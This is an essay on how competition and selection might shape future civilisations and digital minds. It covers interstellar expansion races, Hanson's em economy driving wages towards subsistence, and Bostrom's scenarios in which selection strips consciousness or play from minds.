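The limit on the reachable universe depends on the density of dark energy, the unknown cause of the accelerating expansion, staying constant. Astronomers are no longer sure that it does. In June 2026, *Dark energy is still accelerating the expansion of the universe* (Lea, 2026) reported that the acceleration was continuing. By September, *Scientists study 3,000 supernovas and discover that dark energy may be evolving* (Lea, 2026) described new evidence from exploding stars that dark energy changes over time.

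Some models of fading dark energy would remove the limit. *Thawing quintessence and transient cosmic acceleration in light of DESI* (de Souza, Rodrigues and Alcaniz, 2025) fits one such model to galaxy, supernova and background-radiation data. In that model, the expansion begins to slow again in about 3 billion years, and ships could eventually reach galaxies at any distance. The data favoured neither this model nor constant dark energy. If the model is right, L in the formula has no upper bound, and the slower side would eventually lose nearly everything even if its penalty were only a trillionth.

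Ord gives two reasons to doubt that resources would be unlimited even then. Most matter may have decayed before anyone arrives to use it, and an expanding civilisation would eventually meet others on every side, which would also end the race. If the Eudaimonians met others a billion light-years from home, they could tolerate a penalty about 16 times larger than the one in the table.

The universe might also collapse. *Quintessence and phantoms in light of DESI 2025* (Gialamas, Hütsi and colleagues, 2025) found that one model of decaying dark energy favours a future that may end in collapse, though *Dark energy could be fading* (Schilling, 2026) calls this a remote possibility. A collapse would leave less time for selection. The Eudaimonians would also need the race to finish early enough to leave them some time afterwards.

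### What speed costs

Instructions for later are a very cheap way to pursue other goals. A civilisation might also want to live well during the race, which would use energy that could have gone into launching probes. Sandberg derives a formula that helps to put a price on this. Suppose a civilisation makes a fraction f of its matter into probes and converts the rest, with perfect efficiency, into energy to launch them. Their speed is then

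v = c√(1 − f²)

where c is the speed of light. The table below adds two further quantities. One is the mass a probe needs at launch for each kilogram that it brings to a halt, assuming a perfect rocket whose exhaust is pure light. The other is the lag that results if a civilisation diverts 1% of its resources to other purposes and still launches the same number of probes, each with the same mass.

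| Fraction made into probes (f) | Speed (share of light speed) | Launch mass per kilogram delivered | Lag after 10 billion light-years from diverting 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 86.6% | 3.7 kg | 34 million light-years |
| 0.1 | 99.5% | 20 kg | 1 million light-years |
| 0.01 | 99.995% | 200 kg | 10,000 light-years |

Sandberg's formulas for launching and stopping a ship together imply that the fraction of the original matter that arrives as useful payload is exactly 1 − v/c, where v is the ship's speed and c is the speed of light. Halving the gap between the ship's speed and light speed therefore halves the payload a civilisation can deliver from the same matter.

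Realistic engines need much more fuel. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that to stop a 30-gram machine from 80% of light speed, an antimatter probe must start at about 200 grams and a fusion probe at nearly 14 tonnes. From 99% of light speed, the fusion probe would have to start at more than a billion tonnes. A magnetic sail might slow the probe with less fuel by pushing against the destination galaxy's magnetic field. The expansion of space also slows a coasting probe relative to the galaxies around it, which makes stopping easier but reduces the probe's range.

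The last column of the table shows that diverting 1% slows the Eudaimonians much less when their ships are already close to the speed of light. But a lag of even 10,000 light-years would lose them almost everything to an equally rich rival from a nearby star. Shulman's argument therefore depends heavily on postponing other goals. Goals that can wait take almost nothing away from expansion, but diverting 1% to them during the race could be ruinous as long as extra energy still increases speed.

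A civilisation may even benefit from waiting, because erasing a bit of information takes less energy at lower temperatures. Once the universe has cooled, the same fuel could power far more computation. Sandberg puts the possible loss from using resources too early at a factor of 10^30. Ord treats such figures as upper bounds, because nobody knows whether hardware could work reliably at those temperatures. He also notes that other researchers have questioned the strategy.

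### Limits to speed

Dust in space limits how fast a civilisation can expand, however much energy it uses. At 99% of light speed, a dust grain of about a billionth of a gram would hit a probe with the energy of a grenade. The number of probes needed for one to survive grows exponentially with the distance, the probe's cross-section and the density of dangerous dust. For the longest journeys at this speed, Armstrong and Sandberg estimate that a civilisation would need to launch about 31 probes, each with a cross-section of one square centimetre. With ten times as much dangerous dust, the same formula gives about 700 trillion. They consider their assumptions about dust among the weakest parts of the design.

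Thin gas also heats the front of a fast probe. Sandberg calculates that a cube one metre across would reach the melting point of iron at about 99.7% of light speed. A thin rod a metre long could reach roughly 99.995% before it got that hot.

If both sides have enough resources to reach the same maximum speed, the Locusts' single-mindedness doesn't make them faster. They might still use their extra resources to launch more probes. Sandberg compares these to lottery tickets, since each has some chance of arriving before the competitor's. If every probe has the same chance and the Eudaimonians launch 1% fewer, they still win about 49.7% of the targets. With a ceiling on speed, diverting a small share of resources to other goals therefore causes a small loss rather than a disastrous one.

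Sandberg thinks this lottery is one of the few situations where it would make sense to burn resources on a vast scale. Speed alone does not require it. Suppose a civilisation gathers enough matter from the region around it to launch a set of probes at 87% of light speed. To launch them so fast that their clocks ran 100 million times slower than clocks at home, it would need a region only 464 times as wide, which is tiny compared with the distances the probes could cover.

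### Why the richer side tends to win

Sandberg also considers two groups that set out from the same place at the same time. If each can see what the other is doing, the one with more resources wins. It can send probes of the same mass to the same destinations and use its surplus to make them faster. The poorer group could concentrate on a few valuable targets, but the richer group would see this and do the same. The poorer group's best hope is surprise, which gives it a reason to launch early and in secret.

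This result doesn't depend on motives. A group that starts with 2% more resources than its rival can spend 1% of them on music and still have more left for the race. Strategy can outweigh a much larger difference in resources. In one of Sandberg's examples, a group with 80% of a solar system's resources sends a probe straight to a target 200 light-years away and arrives after 240 years. The poorer group would need 361 years if it left at once. If it first expands into nearby space to collect resources, it can launch a much faster probe and arrive after 214 years. The richer group could have prevented this by claiming those nearby resources itself.

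Hanson commented on the argument and largely agreed with Shulman. He wrote that colonists who control much of the early frontier can end up with much of whatever the race has not burned. But they must first compete as aggressively as everyone else, and use their oases only once these are too far behind the front to affect the race. Hanson thought this would take a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman replied that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a human with that much patience.

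I think this reply addresses self-control but not Hanson's other condition. Eudaimonians who own 1% of the early frontier and match the Locusts' speed will finish with about 1% of the territory.

Shulman did give a reason to expect them to start with more. Launching the first seeds would take enormous resources, and he doubted that many people would support building Locusts. Probes that eventually do something else could offer their sponsors scientific information or protection against alien colonists. Within our galaxy they could even send material home, on slow orbits lasting many millions of years. Another commenter was less confident that sponsors would choose well, since people might pay for private utopias that contained suffering minds. Shulman expected existing trends against cruelty to continue, and thought that people who cared about such suffering could use few resources to create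 happy lives that offset the unhappy ones.

### Short hops and long jumps

The Eudaimonians' patience must also survive copying from probe to probe. Digital error correction can make accidental changes far rarer than biological mutations, but selection could still favour the occasional impatient or single-minded variant. How much chance such variants have to spread depends on how many generations of colonies the race involves.

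Armstrong and Sandberg's scheme of launching probes directly to every reachable galaxy would take only two or three steps. Solar collectors, built from the planet Mercury and placed around the Sun, would power it. At 80% of light speed, the first launch would send about 1.5 billion fusion-powered probes, two for each of 762 million galaxies. This would use about six hours of the collectors' output with 30-gram machines, or about 11,400 years of it with 500-tonne machines, which are Armstrong and Sandberg's cautious upper limit. A civilisation spread over a few stars could use nearly all its energy for its own amusement and still have enough for the launch. Having so few steps would also make it easier for the founders to keep control of the whole project.

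Slower ships would need to stop along the way. According to Sandberg, a probe that accelerates only once, to half the speed of light, can travel about 4 billion light-years before the expansion of space leaves it stranded. If it stops every billion years to refuel and regain its speed, it can travel about 7.5 billion light-years and reach more than six times the volume. The benefit is smaller for ships already very close to light speed. Sandberg suggests that stops might be about 330 million light-years apart, the size of the large voids between galaxies. That would mean roughly 50 stops on the way to the edge of the reachable universe.

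To see how much the number of generations matters, suppose one colony in a million has values that lead it to found 0.1% more successful colonies than the others do, and its descendants inherit those values.

| Route | Generations | Final share of the faster-growing type |
|---|---|---|
| Direct jumps to galaxies, then to stars | 3 | 1.003 in a million |
| Refuelling stops across the reachable universe | 50 | 1.05 in a million |
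| 10-light-year hops across the Milky Way | 10,000 | 2.1% |
| 10-light-year hops over 10 billion light-years | 1 billion | nearly everything |

Even a type that founded ten times as many colonies in each generation would make up only about 0.1% of the total after three generations. A race with few generations helps the Eudaimonians only if they are well represented at the start, because it preserves the mixture of values in the first launch. If that launch consisted almost entirely of Locusts, selection would not have time to change that either.

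Competition might also favour a way of expanding that involves more generations. *Relativistic Colonization* points out that a dormant probe must land and build before it can send copies across its target galaxy. In a galaxy 100,000 light-years wide, spreading those copies takes tens of thousands of years. A rival group could launch 10,000 years later with probes that copy themselves in flight, reach all parts of the galaxy at about the same time, and claim most of it. A delay that hardly matters for travel between galaxies could therefore decide who owns the stars within them. If such probes are possible, societies on board might go through many generations before they arrive.

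Selection can also continue after the colonists land. A galaxy settled in two jumps might contain vast populations of digital minds, which could pass through generations far faster than the probes did. Ord warns that a civilisation's values could drift so far over billions of years that we might say a new civilisation had replaced it. Some of the smallest stars will burn for trillions of years, so most of the generations they support will live after the race to expand is over.

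## Why might copyable minds end up at subsistence income?

Digital minds that never left the solar system could also come under strong selection, because they would have to earn a living. Raising and training a human lawyer takes about 25 years, but an emulated lawyer could be copied and put to work within minutes if a computer were available. In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) argued that this difference would push wages down until they barely covered the cost of running a mind. Economists call this a Malthusian equilibrium, after Thomas Malthus, who argued in 1798 that population tends to grow until most people earn just enough to live on.

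### The lawyer and her copies

The essay's example is an emulated contract lawyer who neither likes nor dislikes the idea of having copies. Somebody offers to pay for a copy, which would start with none of the original's possessions, while she would keep those along with her job and her spouse. She agrees if she thinks the copy would find its life worth living, which depends on whether its wages would cover some minimum standard of living. If wages are well above that minimum, the copy could instead borrow the price of its hardware and repay the loan from its earnings.

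Lawyers who reason this way keep copying themselves as long as the wage exceeds their minimum. Each new copy competes for the same clients and lowers the wage a little. Lawyers with higher minimums stop copying themselves and eventually lose their work, while the one with the lowest minimum continues. The wage ends up near the lowest that any one capable lawyer will accept, and a large fraction of all lawyers are copies of that lawyer.

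Income could fall to subsistence even if most people refused to copy themselves. In law, for example, a small share of lawyers willing to be copied would be enough, as long as there were too many of them to collude to keep wages high. Professions that no emulation has practised would keep higher wages only for a while, because a lender could pay to train one emulation and recover the money from its copies' earnings.

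### How fast wages could fall

Suppose that running an emulation costs $5,000 a year, including hardware, power and cooling, and that workers start out earning $100,000. The first copies then earn $95,000 a year more than they cost, so lenders are eager to pay for others. Suppose also that the number of workers doubles every month while the stock of other capital, such as machines and buildings, stays fixed. A standard model of production is

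Y = A · K^(1/3) · L^(2/3)

where Y is output, K is the stock of other capital, L is the number of workers and A is the level of technology. In a competitive market, a worker's wage equals the extra output from hiring one more worker, which is

w = (2/3) · A · (K/L)^(1/3)

The wage therefore halves whenever the number of workers rises eightfold, which takes three months.

| Months | Workers (start = 1) | Annual wage | Wage minus running cost | Total output (start = 1) |
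|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | $100,000 | $95,000 | 1 |
| 3 | 8 | $50,000 | $45,000 | 4 |
| 6 | 64 | $25,000 | $20,000 | 16 |
| 9 | 512 | $12,500 | $7,500 | 64 |
| 12 | 4,096 | $6,250 | $1,250 | 256 |
| 13 | 8,000 | $5,000 | $0 | 400 |

After 13 months the economy is 400 times its original size and the wage is a twentieth of what it was. Copying stops there, because another copy would not earn enough to cover its running costs.

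Growth in other capital delays this outcome. If machines and buildings doubled every two months, the fall would take 26 months instead of 13. Wages would keep from falling only if other capital grew as fast as the workforce. But as long as an emulation earns more than it costs, investors get a better return from buying another computer to run one than from buying another warehouse.

### The economy in *The Age of Em*

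Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016) expanded the argument into a detailed forecast. He assumes that emulations become cheap within about a century, that nobody understands brains well enough to do more than tweak them, and that other kinds of AI are by then less than halfway to human ability. He also assumes competitive, lightly regulated markets. Once scans of about 1,000 people compete for jobs and about 1,000 useful tweaks are available, he expects almost all wages to fall to within a factor of four of the cost of hardware and utilities.

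Skilled workers would earn little more than anyone else, because a brilliant lawyer is as easy to copy as a mediocre one. Hanson, quoted by the economist Bryan Caplan on Econlib, adds that if firms today hire fewer lawyers than janitors because lawyers cost more, an em economy would employ more lawyers and fewer janitors.

Hanson forecasts that this economy would double about once a month, based on two rough estimates. The first comes from manufacturing. A 3D printer described in 2011 could make half its own parts in about three days. If the other half took just as long, it could copy itself in about a week, and if they took ten times as long, in about five weeks. The second comes from the historical pattern of growth, which he calls a weak clue. According to the book's opening chapters, the human economy doubled about every 250,000 years among foragers, every 1,000 years among farmers and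 every 15 years since industry arrived. Farming therefore sped up growth about 250 times and industry about 67 times. Hanson concludes that another jump of similar size would mean a doubling time between a week and a month, although these rounded figures give three weeks to three months.

A typical em would run about 1,000 times as fast as a human brain, so a month would feel like 83 years to it. To the em, its economy would seem to grow more slowly than ours does to us. Hanson expects the whole era to last only a calendar year or two, which most ems would experience as several millennia.

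In *What's Wrong in Robin Hanson's The Age of Em* (Bet On It), Caplan calls the forecast that the economy will double monthly the book's craziest claim. He thinks zoning laws, scarce resources and hundreds of other bottlenecks would prevent such growth, and in a shorter assessment he says the world economy will never double even in a year. Hanson replied in *Caplan on Age of Em* (Overcoming Bias) that the same reasoning could have ruled out the jumps to farming and industry. I think Caplan is right that the evidence for monthly doubling is thin. But slow growth would not protect wages, which fall when the number of workers grows faster than the rest of the economy. A bottleneck would help workers only if it also limited the supply of computers to run them.

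### A thousand clans

Hanson calls all the em copies descended from one person a clan. In 1994 he thought that billions of copies of the first few dozen people might fill almost every job. By 2016 he expected most wages to go to about 1,000 clans, which would descend from about one person in eight million.

Clans would do much of what families, unions and insurers do now. A clan would bargain over wages, borrow money, be legally liable for what its members did, and police them to protect its reputation. It could also advise each member from the experience of millions of nearly identical copies. Firms would know the main clans well and would discriminate against unfamiliar ones, so new clans would find it hard to enter the market.

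Hanson expects members of these clans to be about as able and driven as Olympic medallists, billionaires and heads of state. They would work perhaps 12 hours in each day they experienced, and would love their jobs. Most would also be comfortable making "spurs", which are copies that carry out a task lasting a few hours and then end or retire to a very slow speed. An em would see ending a spur as forgetting an afternoon rather than as dying. In the 1994 essay, Hanson compares the loss to forgetting a party after drinking too much, and predicts that selection will favour people who see it that way. Someone who refuses to make a copy for a risky venture because it would probably go broke gives up the chance of a rare success that would pay for thousands more copies.

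Hanson argues that farming societies used religion and social pressure to make people conform and work hard, and that these pressures weakened as people grew rich. Because ems would be poor, he expects them to return to some of these older values and be more conservative in this sense than people in rich countries today.

Caplan accepts that employers would copy only a tiny group and asks why they wouldn't choose the most "robot-like" humans, humble workaholics with hardly any personal life. He also expects owners to treat ems as slaves. In a later post, he argues that employers could run a few dozen copies under life-or-death threats to find out how much they can do, then demand the same from the rest. Hanson answers that threats of pain seem to work only for routine physical labour, and that the best analogy for ems is the few hundred most productive people alive, whom nobody motivates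 with torture. He adds that men in the United States, France and Germany worked 68 to 75 hours a week between 1820 and 1850 and were still recognisably human.

In *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, Hanson quotes Caplan's view that the entire analysis depends on who gets emulated, and that no standard theory settles this. I think Caplan is right where values are concerned. The market for ems would sort people much more abruptly than competition to colonise space would. A colonising lineage that is 0.1% slower than its rivals falls behind very gradually, whereas an em who insists on $6,000 a year gets no new copies at all once an equally good one will accept $5,000. Small differences in growth would also have little time to add up. After two years of monthly doubling, a clan that spent 1% of its wealth on music every month would still have 79% as much as an otherwise identical clan that saved everything.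 The initial choice of 1,000 people would therefore affect the population's values far more than the later growth of their clans.

Lenders would reinforce that choice. In the 1994 essay, Hanson predicts that investors would look for capable people with "the most extreme and pliable values", because their copies would be most likely to repay their loans. Once those people filled the labour market, further change would depend on how far values can shift with age or under hard conditions. Hanson suspects that copies in a family of a million would try hard to differ from one another, even in their values, which would give selection more variation to act on.

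He expects selection to favour the lineages that earn the highest long-term return on everything they buy, including copies, training and rest, rather than those that make as many copies as possible. Lineages that were too reluctant to copy themselves would lose out, and so would those that copied themselves for pleasure and ran short of money.

### Is modern prosperity an exception?

Average income can rise only when the economy grows faster than the population. Bostrom uses this to explain why incomes have risen along with population for two centuries, which many people instead take as proof that Malthus was wrong. The economy is growing faster than the population for now because most people don't want as many children as they could have and because children take years to grow up. Neither limit would slow the population growth of minds that could copy themselves instantly.

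Of the two brakes, people's preferences matter more at present. If every woman had nine children, as the Hutterites in Bostrom's example did, nobody died young, and generations were 30 years apart, the population would double about every 14 years, roughly as fast as the world economy does. Hanson calls the present a "dreamtime" because people are poorly adapted to modern conditions and wealth protects them from the consequences. After a fellow member of a mailing list said that running one's mind very fast would make life worse, Hanson (1997) compared it to taking up farming, which spread even though by most accounts it made life worse.

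Bostrom also argues that a guaranteed income scheme would quickly go bankrupt if anyone could make unlimited copies. Suppose a government promised every digital mind $20,000 a year. Paying a million of them would cost $20 billion, or 0.02% of a $100 trillion world economy. If their number doubled every day while the economy doubled every month, the payments would exceed the world's entire output within 13 days. Factories couldn't build computers that fast, but the copies might not need many. Since running costs in Hanson's model are proportional to speed, a computer that could run one mind at normal speed could instead run 1,000 copies at a thousandth of that speed, and each could claim a payment.

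A reader in the discussion under *Superintelligence 18*, a post for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, suggested paying families of copies instead of individuals. Each family would receive one vote and a fixed fraction of the economy, however many members it had, and would have to support any copies it made. This solves the arithmetic problem, because copying would no longer increase a family's payment. But copies that had grown apart might want to leave and form new families, so the reader proposed an annual quota of new families that depended on economic growth. Another participant noted that somebody would need enough power to enforce all this. Families could still choose to be large and poor. Since those families would have the most members, a typical mind might live at subsistence even though every family received the same income.

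### Who would receive the profits?

Some people can be rich even when wages are low. In the worked example, total output rises 400-fold, and the model assigns a third of it to the owners of other capital, so their income also rises 400-fold. The workers receive the other two-thirds but pay it all to whoever supplies the computers and power.

Hanson expects ordinary humans to live comfortably on their investments in this economy. If the economy doubled every month, $10,000 in savings that kept pace with it would grow to about $41 million in a year. Caplan therefore objects to Hanson describing humans as marginalised. He thinks they would be "fabulously wealthy and ultimately in charge", as shareholders are in charge of a firm's staff.

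The benefit would go only to people who own something. Someone whose main asset is the ability to work would see it lose most of its value. In 1994 Hanson advised people to spread their savings widely and look for ways to trade a fraction of their future wages for shares. If some still lost out, he preferred a tax on emulations and their copies to a ban. He noted that if each copy counts as a person, such a tax takes from the poor and gives to the relatively rich.

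In a bleaker scenario from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, most humans might be "idle rentiers who eke out a marginal living on their savings". *Superintelligence 18* presents this as doubtful, because people with some capital would do well unless others took it from them or they had very many children.

Theft may be the larger danger. Caplan supposes that each generation of ems has a 0.5% chance of seizing what humans own. With about 100 em generations a year, humans would have about a 39% chance (1 − 0.995^100) of losing everything within a year. Hanson had argued that ems might spare human property because they would rely on the same laws and financial institutions, and because retired ems would be vulnerable in similar ways. He replied to Caplan that this was only "a reasonable hope" and that he could say little about what would happen after the first year or two. Caplan himself believes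 that employers would select ems for docility, and he expects that docile ems would pose no serious threat.

### What could limit copying?

If every clan worked together, they could restrict the number of copies and keep wages up. In the production model, a cartel that controlled every worker and wanted the largest total surplus would choose L to maximise L · (w − c), where c is the running cost. Since w is proportional to 1/L^(1/3), the surplus is largest when w = 1.5c. Even a perfect cartel would therefore settle for a wage of $7,500, only 50% above the running cost, because at any higher wage the loss of jobs would outweigh the gain in pay. A cartel that cared about each member's income rather than the total would make fewer copies and keep wages much higher, but each clan would then be more tempted to make more copies than agreed.

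Ownership of ems would affect who profits from them more than how many copies are made. Competing firms that owned ems as slaves would still add copies until another one produced no more than it cost to run. Hanson points out that low wages would also remove most of the profit from slavery, since a free em would do the same work for little more than its upkeep. But a firm with exclusive rights to an unusually good worker could earn more by limiting copies and charging a higher price, as software companies do now.

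Laws could limit copying too. The investor Peter McCluskey, in a 2017 essay on his blog Bayesian Investor, thinks governments might delay an em economy by restricting brain scanners or large server farms. But he expects that ordinary people will eventually be able to make the equipment at home, and he doubts that voters would distinguish a well-enforced ban from a symbolic one. Hanson adds that patchy limits would favour whoever was best at evading them.

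### If designed AI comes first

The most damaging objection to Hanson's *The Age of Em* as a forecast is that designed AI may take the jobs before anyone emulates a brain. Scott Alexander raised it in his *Book Review* on Slate Star Codex (2016). Hanson had informally asked AI researchers about their own fields, and they told him that the past twenty years had covered only 5 to 10% of the distance to human ability, which would put the goal centuries away. Alexander replied that formal surveys of hundreds of researchers gave estimates of less than 50 years, and that Hanson had not asked a single neuroscientist when emulation would be possible. He also pointed out that engineers usually build a working machine, such as the Wright brothers' fixed-wing plane, before they understand the biological equivalent.

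Events since then have supported Alexander's view. Designed AIs already do a great deal of skilled work, and nobody has emulated a human brain. In *Alexander on Age of Em*, Hanson defended the book as an account of what would happen if cheap ems were the next great change, and said he had less expertise on how likely that was.

The wage argument also applies to designed AIs. One that could do a lawyer's work for $5,000 a year would pull human lawyers' wages towards that figure. But the consequences for values would differ, because ems would start with the values of the people whose brains they copied, and the market would select among human characters. A designed AI's values would depend on how its developers trained it, and customers would decide which systems ran in large numbers. A designed AI might also own nothing and receive no wage, in which case it would have no income at all, and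 its owners and their customers would share the gains.

McCluskey thinks stranger minds would soon transform Hanson's era, but he says the worry about selection remains as long as power is too dispersed for a central government to enforce strong rules.

### What a worker could still afford

"Near subsistence" covers a wide range. Bayesian Investor (2016), McCluskey's earlier review of the book, asks whether Hanson means wages 50% above subsistence or 1% above it, and McCluskey thinks Hanson hints at the higher figure. A worker can spend a third of its income freely if wages are 50% above subsistence, but only about 1% if they are 1% above. If subsistence means hardware and utilities alone, a worker at the top of Hanson's factor-of-four range has three-quarters of its income to spare.

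Ems would spend little of this money on comfort. In virtual worlds they would never be hungry, cold or ill unless they chose to be, and they could live among beautiful buildings for very little. Time off would be expensive, because an em uses its hardware whether it is working or playing. An em that works 12 hours in 24 must earn at least twice its hourly running cost for each hour of work. A rival that is just as productive but works 14 hours needs only about 1.7 times the running cost, so it can undercut the first by 14%. The rival gains nothing from the longer day if two more hours of rest would have made it correspondingly better at its job. Competition therefore removes any leisure that doesn't raise productivity enough to cover its cost, even if every worker would rather keep it. An em can also cut costs by a factor of two or three by making a rested copy of itself, called a spur, for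 each day's work and ending it afterwards.

A music lover in this economy could love music as much as ever and still have no time for a concert. She might play music while she worked if it helped her concentrate, but to play it for its own sake, she would need income from something other than her labour, or a patron with such income. Owners of capital would have it, and over the year or two that Hanson describes, they could spend part of it on music without falling far behind those who saved everything.

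## What would selection remove from digital minds, and would that be a loss?

Bostrom's 2004 paper describes two ways competition might do more lasting damage than poverty. A worker on subsistence wages may have no time for a concert, but she could still enjoy one if her luck changed. In Bostrom's first scenario, minds hand over function after function to specialised software until nobody conscious remains. In the second, the workers stay conscious, but play, love and leisure disappear from their lives. He presents these as possibilities rather than predictions, to weaken what he calls the Panglossian view that because evolution has produced richer and more intelligent life so far, it will probably continue to do so.

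People can agree about what selection would remove from digital minds and still disagree about whether that would be a loss. Most of the arguments below concern the factual question of what would be removed, and the disagreement over value follows them.

### Minds that outsource themselves

Bostrom's first scenario begins with emulated people who copy themselves. Engineers gradually learn to separate the parts of a mind that do particular jobs, such as arithmetic or language, and connect them to parts of other minds. Modules that follow a common standard can work with more partners and so earn more, which pushes everyone towards the standard. An emulation can then rent an arithmetic module to do its accounts and a language module to write well. Eventually it can rent an executive module that reads its goals and manages its affairs better than the emulation could. Emulations that insist on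 doing these jobs themselves are less efficient, so they lose out over time.

Each trade looks sensible by itself. Suppose an emulation costs $5,000 a year to run, plus $50 if it does its own arithmetic. A rival that rents arithmetic for almost nothing can charge about 1% less for its work. If each such trade removes 1% of the functions a mind still performs for itself, about half of the original functions remain after 69 trades and about 1% after 459. Peter McCluskey describes an even more tempting trade, in which a person gives up a millionth of the features they care about and doubles the amount of everything else.

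Bostrom explains why nobody conscious might remain by pointing to complex things that people already treat as having no experiences of their own. Companies and nations are larger than any human mind, but most people value them only for what they do for their members. At the other extreme, a surgeon who removes a small diseased part of a brain to help the rest doesn't harm anyone. An economy made up of single modules and vast colonies of modules might therefore be far more intricate than ours but contain nobody whose welfare matters, which Bostrom calls an uninhabited society. He doesn't object to machines replacing biological humans, as long as the machines are conscious and their welfare matters.

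The scenario assumes that human-like minds are not the most efficient way to group abilities. Bostrom sees no strong reason to expect that they are, because the human design may be best only for brains made of neurons, which cannot copy their parts or exchange large amounts of data with other brains. But he concedes that they might be. A mathematics module may work well only with a language module tailored to it, and both may need a matching executive module, which would make standard parts nearly useless.

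The early trades also matter much less than the later ones. Using a calculator leaves a person as conscious as before, but someone who hands every decision to an executive module may survive only as a description of what they wanted. If that description includes concerts but not listeners, the modules could keep staging concerts in empty halls even though the recorded values had not drifted.

*Technology will destroy human nature* (2012), an essay that discusses the outsourcing scenario, mentions a laboratory precedent for this kind of loss. In the 1960s the biologist Sol Spiegelman repeatedly copied a virus's RNA in test tubes that supplied everything needed for copying. The strands lost most of their genes because shorter strands copied faster. The essay suggests that AIs without respect for human life might likewise defeat those that protect it. The comparison fits outsourcing at least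 as well, because the RNA lost functions that its surroundings had made unnecessary. But an emulation, unlike RNA, could notice the loss and object.

### Work without play

In Bostrom's second scenario, digital minds could stay conscious but lose interest in much of what people enjoy. People enjoy humour, games, art, dancing, friendship and parenting because wanting these things helped their ancestors survive and reproduce. Under future conditions, the fittest workers might be those who work nonstop at a dull task, such as improving the eighth decimal place of an economic measure. A worker who longs to dance must either take time off or spend effort resisting the urge. Copies with a weaker urge lose less time and effort, so they get more of the work.

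Such workers would not necessarily be miserable. Bostrom (2014), in *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?*, an extract from *Superintelligence*, warns readers not to judge this by imagining how they would feel if they had to work constantly and never saw their families again. How people feel at work today is somewhat better evidence. *Superintelligence 18* lists other considerations from the book, including that employers would probably select people who like working and that emulations would not suffer from injuries. It is less clear whether happiness makes anyone work harder.

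McCluskey is fairly relaxed about this scenario because he thinks designers could make minds enjoy work without removing much of what he values. He suspects work is unpleasant now largely because modern careers require people to plan much further ahead than humans evolved to do. He also expects the work to end once all nearby matter has become efficient computers and the best possible set of probes has left. More work would then gain nothing, so everyone could devote their resources to fun.

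The hope that digital minds will dance once the toil ends is weaker than the hope that they will enjoy their work. Enjoying work takes few resources and may even help, so competition would not obviously remove it. An appetite for dancing uses some resources every day, and it would have to survive the whole period of toil for anyone to want to dance afterwards. McCluskey himself notes that even the tiny amount of storage needed for the instructions to value fun could matter over enough cycles of reproduction.

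### Could showing off save play?

Our ancestors danced and told jokes long before modern wealth protected them from competition. The usual evolutionary explanation is that extravagant behaviour advertises qualities that others can't easily see. A large tail is such a burden that only a healthy peacock can carry one, so peahens benefit from preferring large tails. If advanced minds also have hidden qualities to prove, they might keep poetry, play or even consciousness as a way to show them.

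Bostrom gives three reasons why competition might not preserve displays worth having. First, much of the display in nature serves to attract mates, and digital minds could reproduce by copying themselves instead. Second, digital minds might be able to prove their qualities in ways that use fewer resources. Lenders already rely more on bank statements than on designer suits, and a future auditing firm could inspect a mind directly. Third, the displays that survived might be worthless in themselves. In the potlatch ceremonies of the American Northwest, for example, rival Kwakiutl chiefs publicly destroyed huge amounts of their own wealth.

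The answer about auditing is convincing for abilities, but loyalty may be different. Hanson expects agents to win allies by declaring certain things sacred, and *More On Evolved Values* adds that the more closely others can watch an agent's decisions, the less it can depart from these declarations without looking like a hypocrite. An auditor who can read minds would not need a poem as proof of intelligence, but would also expose anyone who only pretended to love poetry. If allies insisted on a love of poetry, competition might preserve sincere love of it. But they could also insist on devotion to something worthless, so Bostrom's last answer still applies.

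### How quickly would minds change?

McCluskey's main reply to Bostrom concerns the speed and size of the changes. He uses X for whatever people would most regret losing, such as consciousness or happiness, and considers two extremes. A single identifiable change might remove X, or millions of tiny changes might each remove a little of it.

In the first case, he thinks the danger depends on how much X reduces efficiency. If people lost X when they first became software, the emulations without it would multiply so much faster than biological humans that nobody could stop them once they were common. If a later change to an existing emulation removed X, he expects only a small gain in efficiency, so the fastest emulations would have plenty of time to notice and respond.

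A larger growth advantage could make selection much faster. Suppose one mind in a million lacks X, and the number of such minds grows by 0.1% a month relative to the rest. They would take about 770 years to reach 1% of the population. If their number doubled each month relative to the rest, they would take a little over 13 months.

However, a small gain in efficiency can produce a large gain in numbers. In Hanson's labour market, employers choose between nearly identical workers, so one who costs 1% less could win almost all the new jobs. McCluskey's argument is stronger where minds differ in many other ways, or where employers are slow to switch.

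The gradual case worries him more because the incentives at each step push people in a bad direction. He finds a little consolation in the last step, which would remove X altogether, as in the first case, so a selfish person would have little reason to take it. But they would have to recognise that step, and a mind's own report may not be enough to identify it. McCluskey says that even research on human happiness needs to check what people report against how they behave.

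He also questions how much people care about X. People who worried that cameras could steal their souls stopped worrying once cameras became useful. If concern about X also vanishes whenever X is inconvenient, perhaps X was not so important to them. This is a reasonable point about qualities that nobody can detect. It is less persuasive about happiness, since McCluskey accepts that farming or industry may have caused a lasting drop in it. The argument also doesn't help people who care about X and lose out to others who don't.

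What selection removes also depends on who controls copying. A reader's comment on Hanson's *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025) quotes the philosopher Maarten Boudry, who compares AIs with dogs. Dogs meet all of Lewontin's conditions for selection, yet breeders have made most of them meek and friendly. Boudry argues that AIs are still domesticated in this sense because people decide which systems to build and release.

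This kind of selection might favour humour and warmth as long as customers like them. But customers choose based on behaviour, so they could not select for a conscious assistant over an unconscious one that behaved the same way.

### Would any capable mind be conscious?

If software cannot be conscious, emulating everyone would immediately produce Bostrom's uninhabited society, even without competition. Carlsmith discusses this possibility in Forethought's interview *Consciousness and Competition (with Joe Carlsmith)*. He imagines someone who discovers that their brain is a computer made of gold. A silver computer running the same algorithm would behave identically and would also report being conscious. The way the person checks whether they are conscious doesn't depend on the metal, so it would be odd if the gold brain were right that it is conscious and the silver one were wrong.

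Carlsmith finds this convincing, but it assumes that the brain is a computer. Real neurons may rely so heavily on particular molecules that nobody could replace the neurons one at a time with electronics. He also takes seriously the objection that a simulated rainstorm doesn't make anyone wet. Even so, he thinks the arguments that only biological systems can be conscious are much weaker than their supporters believe.

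Carlsmith considers it an open question whether consciousness would survive intense competition. Perhaps every mind becomes conscious once it can introspect and form a basic model of itself and the world. If so, growth-maximisers would be conscious too, because they could hardly do without these abilities. He points out that real locusts are short-sighted and that a cancer dies with the host it kills. But an agent that hoped to take over the universe would have to build excellent spaceships and solve new problems faster than its rivals.

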